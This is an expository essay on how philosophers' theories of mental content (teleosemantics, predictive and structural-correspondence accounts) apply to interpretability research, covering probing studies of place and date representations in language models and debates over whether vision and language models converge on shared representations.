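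For the network that removes noise, researchers could shift the activation from "horse" to "cow", keep the information about darkness and pose, and see whether this brings the restored picture closer to the original. If it does, the later layers used the activation as a sign of a horse, which was a mistake on this picture. If the feature meant "horse, or cow at night", we would expect the later layers to produce something that suits either animal.

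The correction is hard to make. The simplest method is to copy in the activation from another sentence where "waltzes" is a noun, but this assumes that BERT represents the word correctly there. Harding adds that such a swap shows what BERT would do with the activation from a different sentence, which may differ from what it would do with the correct activation for this one.

The definition also gives the wrong result when two errors cancel. Suppose someone asks a language model what season it is in Sydney in January. The model wrongly represents Sydney as being in the northern hemisphere and also misreads "January" as "July", so it gives the right answer, summer. If researchers correct only the hemisphere, the answer changes to winter. The output gets worse, so on Harding's definition the hemisphere feature wasn't misrepresenting anything.

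A more basic limitation is that the researchers choose what counts as a better output. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, such as a loss function. Suppose an image network has to sound an alarm whenever a large animal is on the road. Changing "horse" to "cow" wouldn't affect the alarm, so the activation isn't an error by this measure. Harding leaves the choice open because researchers often want to explain how a model does a task that nobody trained it to do. But any error this identifies is an error by the researchers' standard. The LessWrong dialogue compares a language model that says the earth is flat with a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through the people who read it. To say that the network itself has made a mistake, we need a standard that doesn't depend on an observer.

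### What a state was selected or trained to do

One widely held answer is that a state's function sets the standard for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes these theories, also called teleosemantics, as holding that content depends at least in part on functions. The function of a heart is to pump blood. Hearts also thump, but the noise isn't part of their function because it doesn't help explain why animals have hearts. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it, and teleosemantics treats misrepresentation as a similar kind of failure.

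Ruth Millikan's version is based on the behaviour that a representation produces. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly in a direction and for a distance that match the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. This response helped earlier colonies survive because it led bees to nectar, so the dance represents nectar 400 metres away towards the sun. If the nectar has gone, the dance is false, even though the bees respond as usual.

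Fred Dretske based content on learning instead of evolution. For example, an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates a peanut on the right. The animal's internal response to the light comes to represent the peanut's position, because that information explains why the habit formed.

Shea combines these ideas in the term "task function", which means an outcome that a system can produce in a range of conditions and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function. Correct representation helps explain why the system achieves the outcome, and misrepresentation helps explain why it fails.

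Shea applies this to a simplified frog. When a fly passes, a cell in the frog's eye becomes active and the tongue darts to the matching location. The cell also becomes active when an experimenter moves a small black pellet on a wire. Fodor argued that if all the little black things in the frogs' past had been flies, natural selection couldn't determine whether the cell represents flies or little black things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that the flies' size and color did nothing to keep frogs alive. Frogs with this reflex survived because they caught something nutritious, so the cell is in error when it responds to a pellet.

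The same reasoning excludes "fly or pellet", since catching pellets never helped a frog. It also excludes the pattern of shadow on the frog's retina, although the cell may correlate more closely with the shadow than with flies. The cell's correlation with flies directly explains how frogs catch them, whereas the shadow helps explain this only because it correlates with flies. Shea accepts that the theory can't distinguish "fly" from "flying nutritious object", and argues that a system this simple may have no more precise content.

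Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, disagrees that the frog makes an error when it snaps at a pellet. On her view, content depends on what the animal can tell apart. The frog can't tell flies from pellets, and its detector is working normally when it responds to a pellet. Shea replies that a state can misrepresent even when every part of the system is working as it should, if the environment differs from the one in which the behaviour developed.

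The dispute about the frog's cell also applies to the X-ray classifier's feature. The feature responds to the mark, but training rewarded the classifier for matching the correct diagnosis. If the mark was correlated with pneumonia in the training images, responding to it helped only because of that correlation. Shea's reasoning therefore suggests that the feature represents pneumonia, so its activation on a healthy X-ray with a mark would be an error. Neander's reasoning suggests that the feature represents the mark, so the same activation would be correct.

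If Shea is right, the researchers' label correctly states the feature's content, though their experiments didn't show this. The label would still be wrong about what the feature detects, and the feature would fail at any hospital whose scanner prints no mark. So a true claim about what a feature represents doesn't show that the feature is reliable.

Philosophers disagree about whether teleosemantics solves the disjunction problem. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher reports that three colleagues thought nobody had ever properly solved the problem, but credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress.

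### What training rewards in a language model

For a neural network, the obvious stabilising process is training. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams uses Shea's account to work out what task different kinds of training give a language model.

Most language models start with pre-training, in which the model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that actually comes next more probable. If the text says that the earth is flat, the procedure makes "flat" more probable, just as it would for a true sentence. True sentences may be common in the training data, but they shape the model because they are frequent, not because they are true. Williams concludes that a model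 with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

Many models then go through training on human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and its ratings become the reward for further training. If the reviewers prefer honest and accurate answers, a false answer tends to get a lower reward because it is false. So the model can acquire the task of giving true answers.

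Williams illustrates the difference with a model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody retrains the model. Most people still write "Warsaw", so the answer remains a success if the model's task is to produce probable text, but it is now a failure if the task is to state the capital correctly. Two models with these different tasks might give the same answers to every question, yet "Warsaw" would be an error for only one of them.

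Human feedback rewards truth only indirectly, through the reviewers' judgments. A reviewer who hadn't heard about the move would still prefer "Warsaw". If the model's task is to give answers that reviewers approve of, then "Warsaw" remains a success until they learn the news. As in Shea's question about the frog, we can ask whether the answers' truth explains the reward, or only their appearance of truth. That probably varies by subject, depending on how well reviewers can check the answers. Feedback from a program that checks a sum or runs some code would depend less on anyone's beliefs.

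These verdicts concern the model's answers, but an internal feature can be wrong even when the answer succeeds. Williams describes a pre-trained model that has to imitate someone who knows little geography. It might first represent the real capital and then choose a wrong city that the person would probably name. After the move, its internal state about Poland would be wrong, although the text it produced could still be highly probable. Another pre-trained model with the same task might rely only on which city names tend to follow which country names, so it would have no internal state about the real capital that could be wrong. To find out which kind of model they have, researchers would need to know whether a match with capitals or a match with word statistics explains its success.

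The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière also give human feedback a large role without making it essential. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they argue that it strengthens the connection between a model's internal states and things in the world, but allow that some models have such a connection in limited domains without it.

Harding mentions several complications in inferring a model's task from its history. A model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, and it is unclear whether this counts as a stabilising process. People stop using models that do badly, which is a kind of selection among models. Pre-training and later training also use different objectives, so a feature may have formed because it helped to predict text and survived later training because it helped to produce true answers. Someone applying Shea's account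 would then have to determine which of these outcomes the feature's activation explains.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" would walk, talk and give thoughtful answers to questions, as *What really lives in the swamp* puts it in stating the objection to teleosemantics. It seems to have mental representations, but teleosemantics implies that it has none because it has no history of selection or learning.

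A neural network could have a similar double if someone filled in a language model's billions of settings with random numbers that happened to match those of a trained model. (An ordinary copy isn't like this, because its settings come from the original's training.) The two networks would give the same outputs and respond identically to every probe and intervention. Yet on a theory based on training history, a feature's activation could be an error in the trained network while the same feature represented nothing in the double.

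Millikan replies that Swampman doesn't belong to the human species, which is a historical kind, so we have no good reason to extend generalisations about people to it. Shea finds this incomplete because some generalisations about people do apply to Swampman, which would fall from a cliff in the same way as any human. Millikan therefore needs to explain why generalisations about content don't apply to it.

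Shea's own reply is that the new creature has nothing yet for representation to explain. We use correct and incorrect representation to explain success and failure, and without a history there is no basis for calling any of the creature's behaviour successful. He imagines two machines that arise by chance. Catcher reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser reaches slightly to one side, so each object glances off the edge of its hand. If success were whatever a system reliably does, Misser would count as successful each time an object glanced off its hand.

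Suppose a chance internal change makes Catcher behave exactly like Misser. If only its present dispositions matter, Catcher has started succeeding at a different task, even though we might want to say that it now misrepresents where objects are going. If Catcher had a history in which catching objects brought some benefit, we could call the new behaviour a failure.

On Shea's view, Swampman would begin to acquire representations as soon as it learned from feedback, so representation doesn't require a long evolutionary history. His theory covers only fairly simple, unconscious representations, so he leaves open whether Swampman's conscious thoughts have content from the start.

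The first of these points helps less with the accidental language model, which might never learn anything, since a model's settings often stay fixed while people use it. Shea allows that people can give a system a function by adopting it for a purpose, so the network could acquire one when a company started using it to answer questions. But its standard of error would then come from its users, much as it does in Harding's test.

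Rosa Cao raises a related objection, that historical theories fit poorly with scientific practice. Psychologists and neuroscientists freely posit representations, and they usually study how a system works now rather than its history. The objection also has some force for interpretability. If the historical theories are right, no experiment on a trained network can fully establish what its features represent, because researchers also need to know what the training data contained and what the training rewarded. Unlike biologists, though, they can sometimes look this up.

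### Errors as bad predictions

A commenter on the *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* dialogue proposes a standard that doesn't depend on a state's history. On this view, a "horse" state that a cow activates is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. But if the observer expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse, or cow at night" may accurately describe what the state means.

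The commenter objects to teleosemantics because people can be wrong about things that didn't matter for their survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. This objection is stronger against theories based only on evolution than against Shea's, since people can learn to tell stars from comets from feedback. The predictive account does have the advantage of treating Swampman and Davidson alike. Researchers could also apply it without knowing how a network was trained, by checking what the network predicts when the feature is active.

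The account has trouble with single errors. Suppose, as before, that the feature is active on 90 horses and 10 cows at night. A network that gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 whenever the feature is active has an average loss of 0.469 bits, and one that gives it 0.98 has a worse average loss of 0.591 bits. The first network is well calibrated and can't do better without other information, so it is hard to say that it is mistaken about any particular cow. It also isn't clear which state is in error when a prediction is bad. Someone who predicts that a horse will bark may have recognised the horse correctly and be wrong about what horses do.

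Predictions themselves have content, which creates a further problem. The flashlight test assumes that the observer's expectation is about a horse, which raises the original question of what makes it about a horse rather than "horse, or cow at night". A language model's predictions avoid this problem because they are probabilities for tokens, which anyone can compare with the next token. But for a model that predicts only text, "Warsaw" is a good prediction for as long as people keep writing it. The account therefore leads to Williams's conclusion about the pre-trained model and doesn't show that the model has made an error about Poland.

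### Whether theories of content assume what they should explain

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) raises a different worry about theories of content. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, and argues that teleosemantics and several rival theories start from a system that already has them.

Wu agrees that natural selection doesn't involve representation. The problem arises instead because teleosemantics assigns content to a state shaped by selection only if the rest of the system also uses that state to guide its behaviour. Wu argues that such a system is already organised to use representations, so the theory can't explain where that organisation came from. Explaining it by an earlier stage of evolution raises the same question about that stage.

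Wu argues that it matters where an explanation stops, even if a defender replies that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Geneticists could explain inheritance by genes before anyone knew what genes were made of, because they weren't trying to explain genes themselves. But genetic copying couldn't explain the first thing that copied itself.

The argument seems less convincing for simple systems such as the frog. We can describe a cell that triggers a tongue dart when its activity crosses a threshold, and explain how this helped frogs survive, without calling anything a representation. Wu would say that this leaves out why the cell's activity counts as a representation. Shea answers that calling it one is justified if this explains the frog's successes and failures better than the causal story alone. Whether that is enough depends on whether we want to explain how representation began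 or when it is reasonable to call something a representation.

Wu says the argument isn't directed at theories of what determines a state's content, so it leaves the teleosemantic standard of error intact for systems that do represent. But it means we can't show that a language model represents anything just by pointing out that training shaped its internal states. Wu distinguishes representations from statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, and suggests that language models may have only the latter, citing studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when a problem's logical structure conflicted with familiar word patterns. The models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026, so these studies are poor evidence about current models.

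## What counts as a match between internal and external structure

The hemisphere feature and the X-ray feature might each represent a single condition, such as being a southern city. A network could also match the world if relations among many of its internal states mirror relations among many things. For example, a language model's activations for cities might be laid out like a map, with neighbouring cities close together. Some researchers take layouts like this as evidence that a model trained only on text represents the world that the text describes. That evidence is weaker if a layout could easily match the world for some other reason.

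### Relations that mirror relations

Williams describes a structural correspondence as a map that preserves relations. Let V be a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and E a set of external things with a relation S among them. A map m, which assigns each state in V to a thing in E, is a structural correspondence if, for all states a and b,

R(a, b) holds if and only if S(m(a), m(b)) holds

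The two relations can be of different kinds. A difference between two numbers can mirror a distance in kilometres, for instance.

Suppose four cities lie along a straight railway running east, and a network's activation for each city is a single number. The table gives three possible sets of these numbers.

| City | Position | Proportional values | Stretched values | Scrambled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
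| A | 0 km | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 100 km | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 300 km | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 600 km | 4.0 | 40 | 2 |

The proportional values preserve order and distance, since every 100 km corresponds to a difference of 0.5. The stretched values preserve the order and each city's nearest neighbour, but the distances are badly out of proportion.

The scrambled values preserve neither order nor distance, because B has the lowest value and D the next. But each city has its own value, so anyone with a list matching values to cities could look up the positions exactly. If the cities are equally common, the scrambled and proportional values both carry 2 bits of information about which city it is. So a perfect correlation between states and cities doesn't imply a structural correspondence under the obvious relation, "smaller than".

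Real matches are never exact, so researchers measure how closely the relations agree.

### Why matches are cheap

There are 24 ways to pair four different numbers with four cities, A to D, and in one of them the numbers increase from A to D. If we can choose the pairing after seeing the numbers, we can always find this match. Experiments on networks avoid this problem because the input fixes the pairing. The activation for city B is the one the network computes when given B's name. Random numbers would then have a 1 in 24 chance of increasing from A to D.

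Fixing the pairing isn't enough if we can still choose the relation. Suppose we say that one scrambled value "comes before" another if it appears earlier in the list 3, 1, 4, 2. The scrambled values then match the railway perfectly.

The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 as an objection to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose someone claims that physical things stand in some relation that has the same structure as a relation among our perceptions. Newman replied that this is true of any collection with enough things in it, because we can pair each perception with a thing and call two things "related" whenever their paired perceptions are. We therefore learn nothing from the claim except how many things there are.

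If the activations for 1,000 cities are all different, they trivially match the cities' locations under *some* relation. A claim that they match is informative only if it specifies which relation among the activations matches which relation among the locations.

### Fitting invented coordinates

Choosing a natural relation doesn't remove the problem if the map has enough freedom. The activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model released in 2023, have 4,096 entries. Suppose researchers record its activations for 1,000 cities and train a linear probe to predict each city's latitude, without any penalty on large weights. Put the activations in a table X with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and the latitudes in a list **y**. The probe needs weights **w** such that X**w** = **y**. If no row of X is a weighted sum of the others (the rows are linearly independent), one solution is

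**w** = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**y**

as we can check by multiplying both sides by X. Nothing in this formula depends on where **y** came from. The probe fits real latitudes perfectly, but it would fit random numbers perfectly too.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose two cities have activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and made-up latitudes of 40 and −7. A linear probe with weights (40, −7, 0) gives exactly these latitudes. For a third city with activation (1, 1, 0), the same probe predicts 33, whatever the city's actual latitude.

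The first test is how well the map works on cities it wasn't fitted to. Researchers usually report R², which is 0 when predictions are as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative when they are worse. On new cities, a map fitted to invented latitudes has an R² of zero or less on average.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels, giving each city another city's coordinates, and repeat the procedure to see what score the procedure produces by itself. Comparing the network with an untrained one shows how much of the score comes from training. An untrained network still passes on some information about its input, such as whether a name ends in "-ville" or "-grad", and a probe can learn where such names are common. Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that earlier studies found probes can already reach high accuracy on networks with random settings.

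The map should also be simple, and researchers should choose its form in advance. If they try many layers and kinds of map and report the best result, they will probably find some match. A flexible enough map can also create the match itself, as unrestricted alignment maps do. Finally, the external relations should matter for reasons independent of the network. Distance in kilometres meets this condition, but a relation invented to fit the activations doesn't.

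A match that passes all these checks is unlikely to be an accident, though the network may still not depend on it.

### Colour terms

An early study of this kind used colours, whose relations psychologists had measured long before. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared three language models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances correspond to how different two colours look to people. They used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common colour terms. For each term, they averaged the coordinates of the samples that people had given that name.

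They then measured the similarity of every pair of terms in the model and in CIELAB, and calculated how well the two rankings of pairs agreed. This comparison doesn't require a trained map. When BERT read simple sentences that differed only in the colour term, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for full agreement) was 0.24 at the best layer and averaged 0.19 over all layers. When they shuffled the colours, no correlation was significant.

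The match is real but modest, and simpler methods did almost as well. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, had a correlation of 0.23. Tables of how often colour terms occur near other words had correlations of 0.11 to 0.17.

Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map from activations to CIELAB coordinates, but the results are weaker evidence than the rank correlations. On held-out samples, BERT's best layer explained 76 percentage points more of the variance than the same procedure did with shuffled colours. FastText and the co-occurrence tables scored nearly as high, at 70 to 72 points, and almost any vectors would probably score well. The researchers made each colour sample's vector by averaging the vectors of the terms people had used for it, so every sample's vector was a mixture of the same 18 term vectors. If those 18 are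 linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any 18 colours, whatever the model has learned. It will then predict a new sample well as long as people's names for the sample were informative. Shuffling the colours doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the colours and people's names for them.

These models date from 2018 to 2020 and are tiny by current standards, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Larger BERT models matched CIELAB more closely than smaller ones, which suggests that newer models would match it better.

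### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside pretrained Llama-2 and Pythia language models. They ran 39,585 place names through each model, recorded the activation at each name's last token, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for dates, such as when 37,539 historical figures died. The probes couldn't have fitted arbitrary coordinates, because they penalised large weights and there were many more places than entries in each activation vector.

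For the largest model, Llama-2-70B, R² on held-out names was 0.911 for places worldwide, 0.864 for the United States, 0.359 for New York City and 0.835 for years of death. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model could produce such scores without anything like a map. Suppose it has a separate feature for each country, and these features are at right angles to one another and equally far apart, so Chile is no closer to Argentina than to Norway. A linear probe could still learn to multiply each country's feature by that country's coordinates, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probe, and the model would represent only which country each city is in.

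To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole country left out, then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would give 0.5. Leaving a country out raised the average error for Llama-2-70B from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the models had learned spatial features, because features for larger regions could have the same effect.

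*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives more reason to take the country explanation seriously. It reproduced the results for Llama-2-7B and compared them with those of a hypothetical predictor that assigns every place the average coordinates of its country. This predictor has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the R² for any of the language models. So a high R² on this dataset mostly shows that the probe can identify which country a place is in.

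Barenholtz ran the same probes on static word vectors like fastText's, which involve no processing of the name in context. One set, Wikipedia2Vec, has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so it distinguishes places that share a name. The table gives results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. The third column shows how well predictions ordered places within a country.

| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
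|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Fixed word associations can therefore support a recognisable map. The comparison somewhat favours Wikipedia2Vec, because it starts with the right article for each place and the dataset came from Wikipedia. R² also understates how well the language models do, since Pythia's typical error is half that of Wikipedia2Vec even though their R² is almost the same.

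Another of Barenholtz's tests is evidence that the models contain more than country membership. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. This probe could not place countries (R² was at most 0.01), but within countries, its predictions for Llama-2-7B correlated with true latitude (0.55) and true longitude (0.53). So the activations contain some finer-scale geography, only part of which is also in the static vectors.

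When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every set of vectors did worse than predicting the average. This would be surprising if the models stored latitude and longitude along two straight directions, but it doesn't rule out a map with a different shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that models represent geographic maps as curved sheets, and a linear probe fitted to part of a curved sheet could make large errors on the rest.

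Garg asked how much a probe could learn from spelling alone. Garg's baseline saw only which sequences of two to four characters occur in a name, and was trained and tested on the same names as the published probes. Its R² was 0.61 for places worldwide, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York City. Garg then calculated how much of the remaining room for improvement the published probes had used:

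(probe's R² − baseline's R²) / (1 − baseline's R²)

For Llama-2-70B and places worldwide, this is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%. For New York City, the score of 0.36 is within the margin of error of the spelling baseline. Many place names there contain a borough or a street number, so the result is not good evidence that the model has a map of the city.

All these results come from 2023 models, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Barenholtz notes that larger models may have more than coarse sorting by country and century.

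### Maps that are already in the text

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* explains why word associations contain a map. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and how often two dates occur together depends mainly on the time between them. The researchers prove that word vectors trained on text with this property form a corresponding shape: a circle for the months of the year, a curved line for historical dates and a curved sheet for places. They found the same shapes in larger language models.

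This makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the maps, and so does a result from Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026). In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, they used a simple projection to recover meaningful chronological and spatial order from models' output vectors. They trained no probe, so the order can't have come from one.

But it does not rule out the other rival explanation that Williams describes. If the statistics of place names match geography, and a model's activations match those statistics, then the activations will match geography too. The model may be tracking how people use the word "Oslo" and match the city's position only as a side effect. None of the usual checks can exclude this, because both matches also hold for held-out cities.

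To separate the two explanations, Barenholtz suggests using items whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours would imply. For example, a story could place a town called Nova Bergen in southern Chile. If the activation for the town moved to Chile on the map, the name's usual associations couldn't fully explain the result, though the other words in the story still could.

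### Agreement between models

Another way to argue that models match the world is to show that they match each other. Two models trained on different kinds of data might organise things the same way because the data have a common source. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

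Huh and colleagues measured agreement by comparing nearest neighbours. Take n photographs with captions, a vision model f that processes the photographs and a language model g that processes the captions. For photograph i, let N_f(i) be the k photographs whose activations in f are closest to its own, and let N_g(i) be the k photographs whose captions are closest in g. The alignment of the two models is the average share of neighbours in common:

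alignment = (1/n) Σ |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)| / k

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more aligned with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more aligned with vision models, even though the two kinds of model had learned from different kinds of data. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, which means that they shared, on average, between one and two of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. That is far more than chance, since unrelated models compared on 1,024 photographs would score about 0.01 for any pair of layers, but far less than if both models arranged the photographs in the same way. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

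They also give a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one image and one text. Certain training methods make the similarity between two items approach, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Because images and texts correspond one to one with events, these probabilities are the same for both. A vision model and a language model would therefore arrive at the same similarities. As an illustration, the researchers derived a layout of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, and it resembled both the layout from text and CIELAB.

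Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and some sentences have no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They found that more detailed captions improved alignment, as we would expect if missing information is one reason alignment is imperfect.

### What survived recalibration

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that widely used measures of similarity rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of entries in an activation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities of all pairs of items at once, has a chance level that grows with the ratio of entries to items. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report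 the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare.

Their correction is to shuffle the pairing between photographs and captions many times and recalculate the score each time, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and s is the real score on a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

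For example, if s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models like those in the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, so most of the apparent convergence measured by CKA had come from size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. Huh and colleagues used nearest neighbours for their main evidence, so that evidence still holds.

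However, it supports the weaker claim that the models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart they are, even over short distances. They are like the proportional and stretched values in the railway example, which give each city the same nearest neighbour but very different distances. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis and call it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

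Even agreement about neighbours depends on how researchers measure it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that alignment falls as the number of items grows. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier might be any ten dogs, while in a very large one they might all be terriers in the same pose. The fall in alignment fits the paper's other finding that vision and language models agreed on broad classes almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but much less on the order within a class. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that newer language models still align better as they become more capable, provided the captions are clean and informative. But alignment between vision and language models remained well below that between models of the same kind.

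A further difficulty is that one photograph can have many captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. A model can therefore have a low alignment score because it is sensitive to wording, even if it captures the scene well. Correcting for this changed which models ranked highest.

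A more demanding test is to match photographs with captions without being told any of the pairs. If two layouts have the same shape, their shapes alone should let us line them up, just as the unequal gaps between the four cities would let us work out which proportional value belongs to which city. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on five datasets in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*. It worked on a collection of everyday photographs and failed on the other four, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. So the structure that models share seems strong enough for this kind of matching in some domains but not in others.

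### Why agreement does not fix content

Landau and Keren argue that even perfect agreement between future models wouldn't show what the models represent. Measures of alignment compare the relations among one model's activations with the relations among another's, not with relations in the world. These measures also don't distinguish correct activations from errors, so they don't help solve the disjunction problem.

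Two X-ray classifiers trained on images from the hospital with the marked scanner might both group the marked images together, and so give every image the same neighbours. Their agreement would be far above chance, however many shuffles it was tested against, and it would have a common cause in the world. But it wouldn't show whether either classifier represents pneumonia or the mark.

Landau and Keren take the recalibration as further support because it shows that larger models can appear more aligned by accident. But shuffling tests only whether the agreement is accidental, which is a separate problem. Agreement that passes the test is still compatible with several accounts of what the models represent, including one in which both track regularities in how people photograph and describe things.

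Huh and colleagues can reply that their hypothesis is about a shared statistical model of whatever produces the data. Landau and Keren have less to object to in that modest reading, because they are criticizing the stronger claim that the models are recovering the structure of reality itself. They argue that to support the stronger claim, researchers would have to identify which internal states have content and explain how those states contribute to the models' successes and failures.

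## When the match itself explains success

A network's internal structure can match the world, or another network, without the match helping it to do anything. Many philosophers who base content on structural correspondence therefore also require the system to exploit the correspondence, so that how well it does its task depends on how close the match is. Shea holds this view. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) also takes it, and begins with the example of paper maps. Someone with an accurate map of a city is more likely to reach their destination than someone with an inaccurate one, because the accurate map matches the streets better.

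Gładziejewski and Miłkowski mean this as a causal claim, using the philosopher James Woodward's definition of causation. X causes Y if there are circumstances in which changing X, and no other variable, would change Y. Here X is how closely the internal structure matches its target, and Y is how well the system performs. If the system exploits the match, improving the match improves performance and degrading it worsens performance.

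A test of whether the match explains success must change the match without affecting success by some other route. Pouring ink over a map will make its owner get lost, but this doesn't test the match, because the ink also makes the map unreadable. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect a closer match to improve performance only up to a point, because a map that showed every paving stone would be slow to use, and an internal model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly.

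Williams, drawing on Shea, splits the condition into two parts. *Causal sensitivity* means that the system's later processing responds to the relations among its internal states. *Success relevance* means that the system's success depends on how closely those relations match the target.

Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and their order from palest to darkest happens to match the order of the person's friends by height. Nothing in the brain compares the colours of neurons, so this match fails the test of causal sensitivity. Now suppose that distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to how far apart the patterns are, but a closer match with the asteroids wouldn't help the frog catch flies, so the match is irrelevant to its success.

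### What ordinary interventions leave untested

Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words of the song have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. If an experimenter lowered the pitch and the glass survived, that would show that the sound matters, but not whether the meaning does.

Ablation, steering and interchange interventions change an internal state and show that the output depends on it. To test whether the match between that state and what it represents also matters, researchers have to vary how close the match is and measure the network's success.

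The four cities on a railway illustrate the difference. Their positions were 0, 100, 300 and 600 km, and the network's best-case values for them were 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0. Suppose the network estimates the travel time between two cities by subtracting one value from the other and doubling the result. For B and C this gives 2 × (2.5 − 1.5), or 2 hours, which is right for a train that covers the 200 km between them at 100 km/h.

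If an experimenter changes B's value from 1.5 to 1.8, the answer for B and C falls to 1.4 hours. This shows causal sensitivity. To test for success relevance, the experimenter would try several values for B and measure the average error over all six pairs of cities. The experimenter could also change the world instead of the network, for example by moving station B to the 160 km mark.

| Value for B | Average error with B at 100 km | Average error with B at 160 km |
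|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1.6 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1.8 | 18 minutes | 0 minutes |

Within each row the network gives the same answers in both cases. Its internal state determines those answers, but whether they are right also depends on the railway. This is one way to see why Gładziejewski and Miłkowski insist that the match itself plays a causal role that the internal state alone can't account for. The meaning of the soprano's words plays no such role, because it has no effect on the glass.

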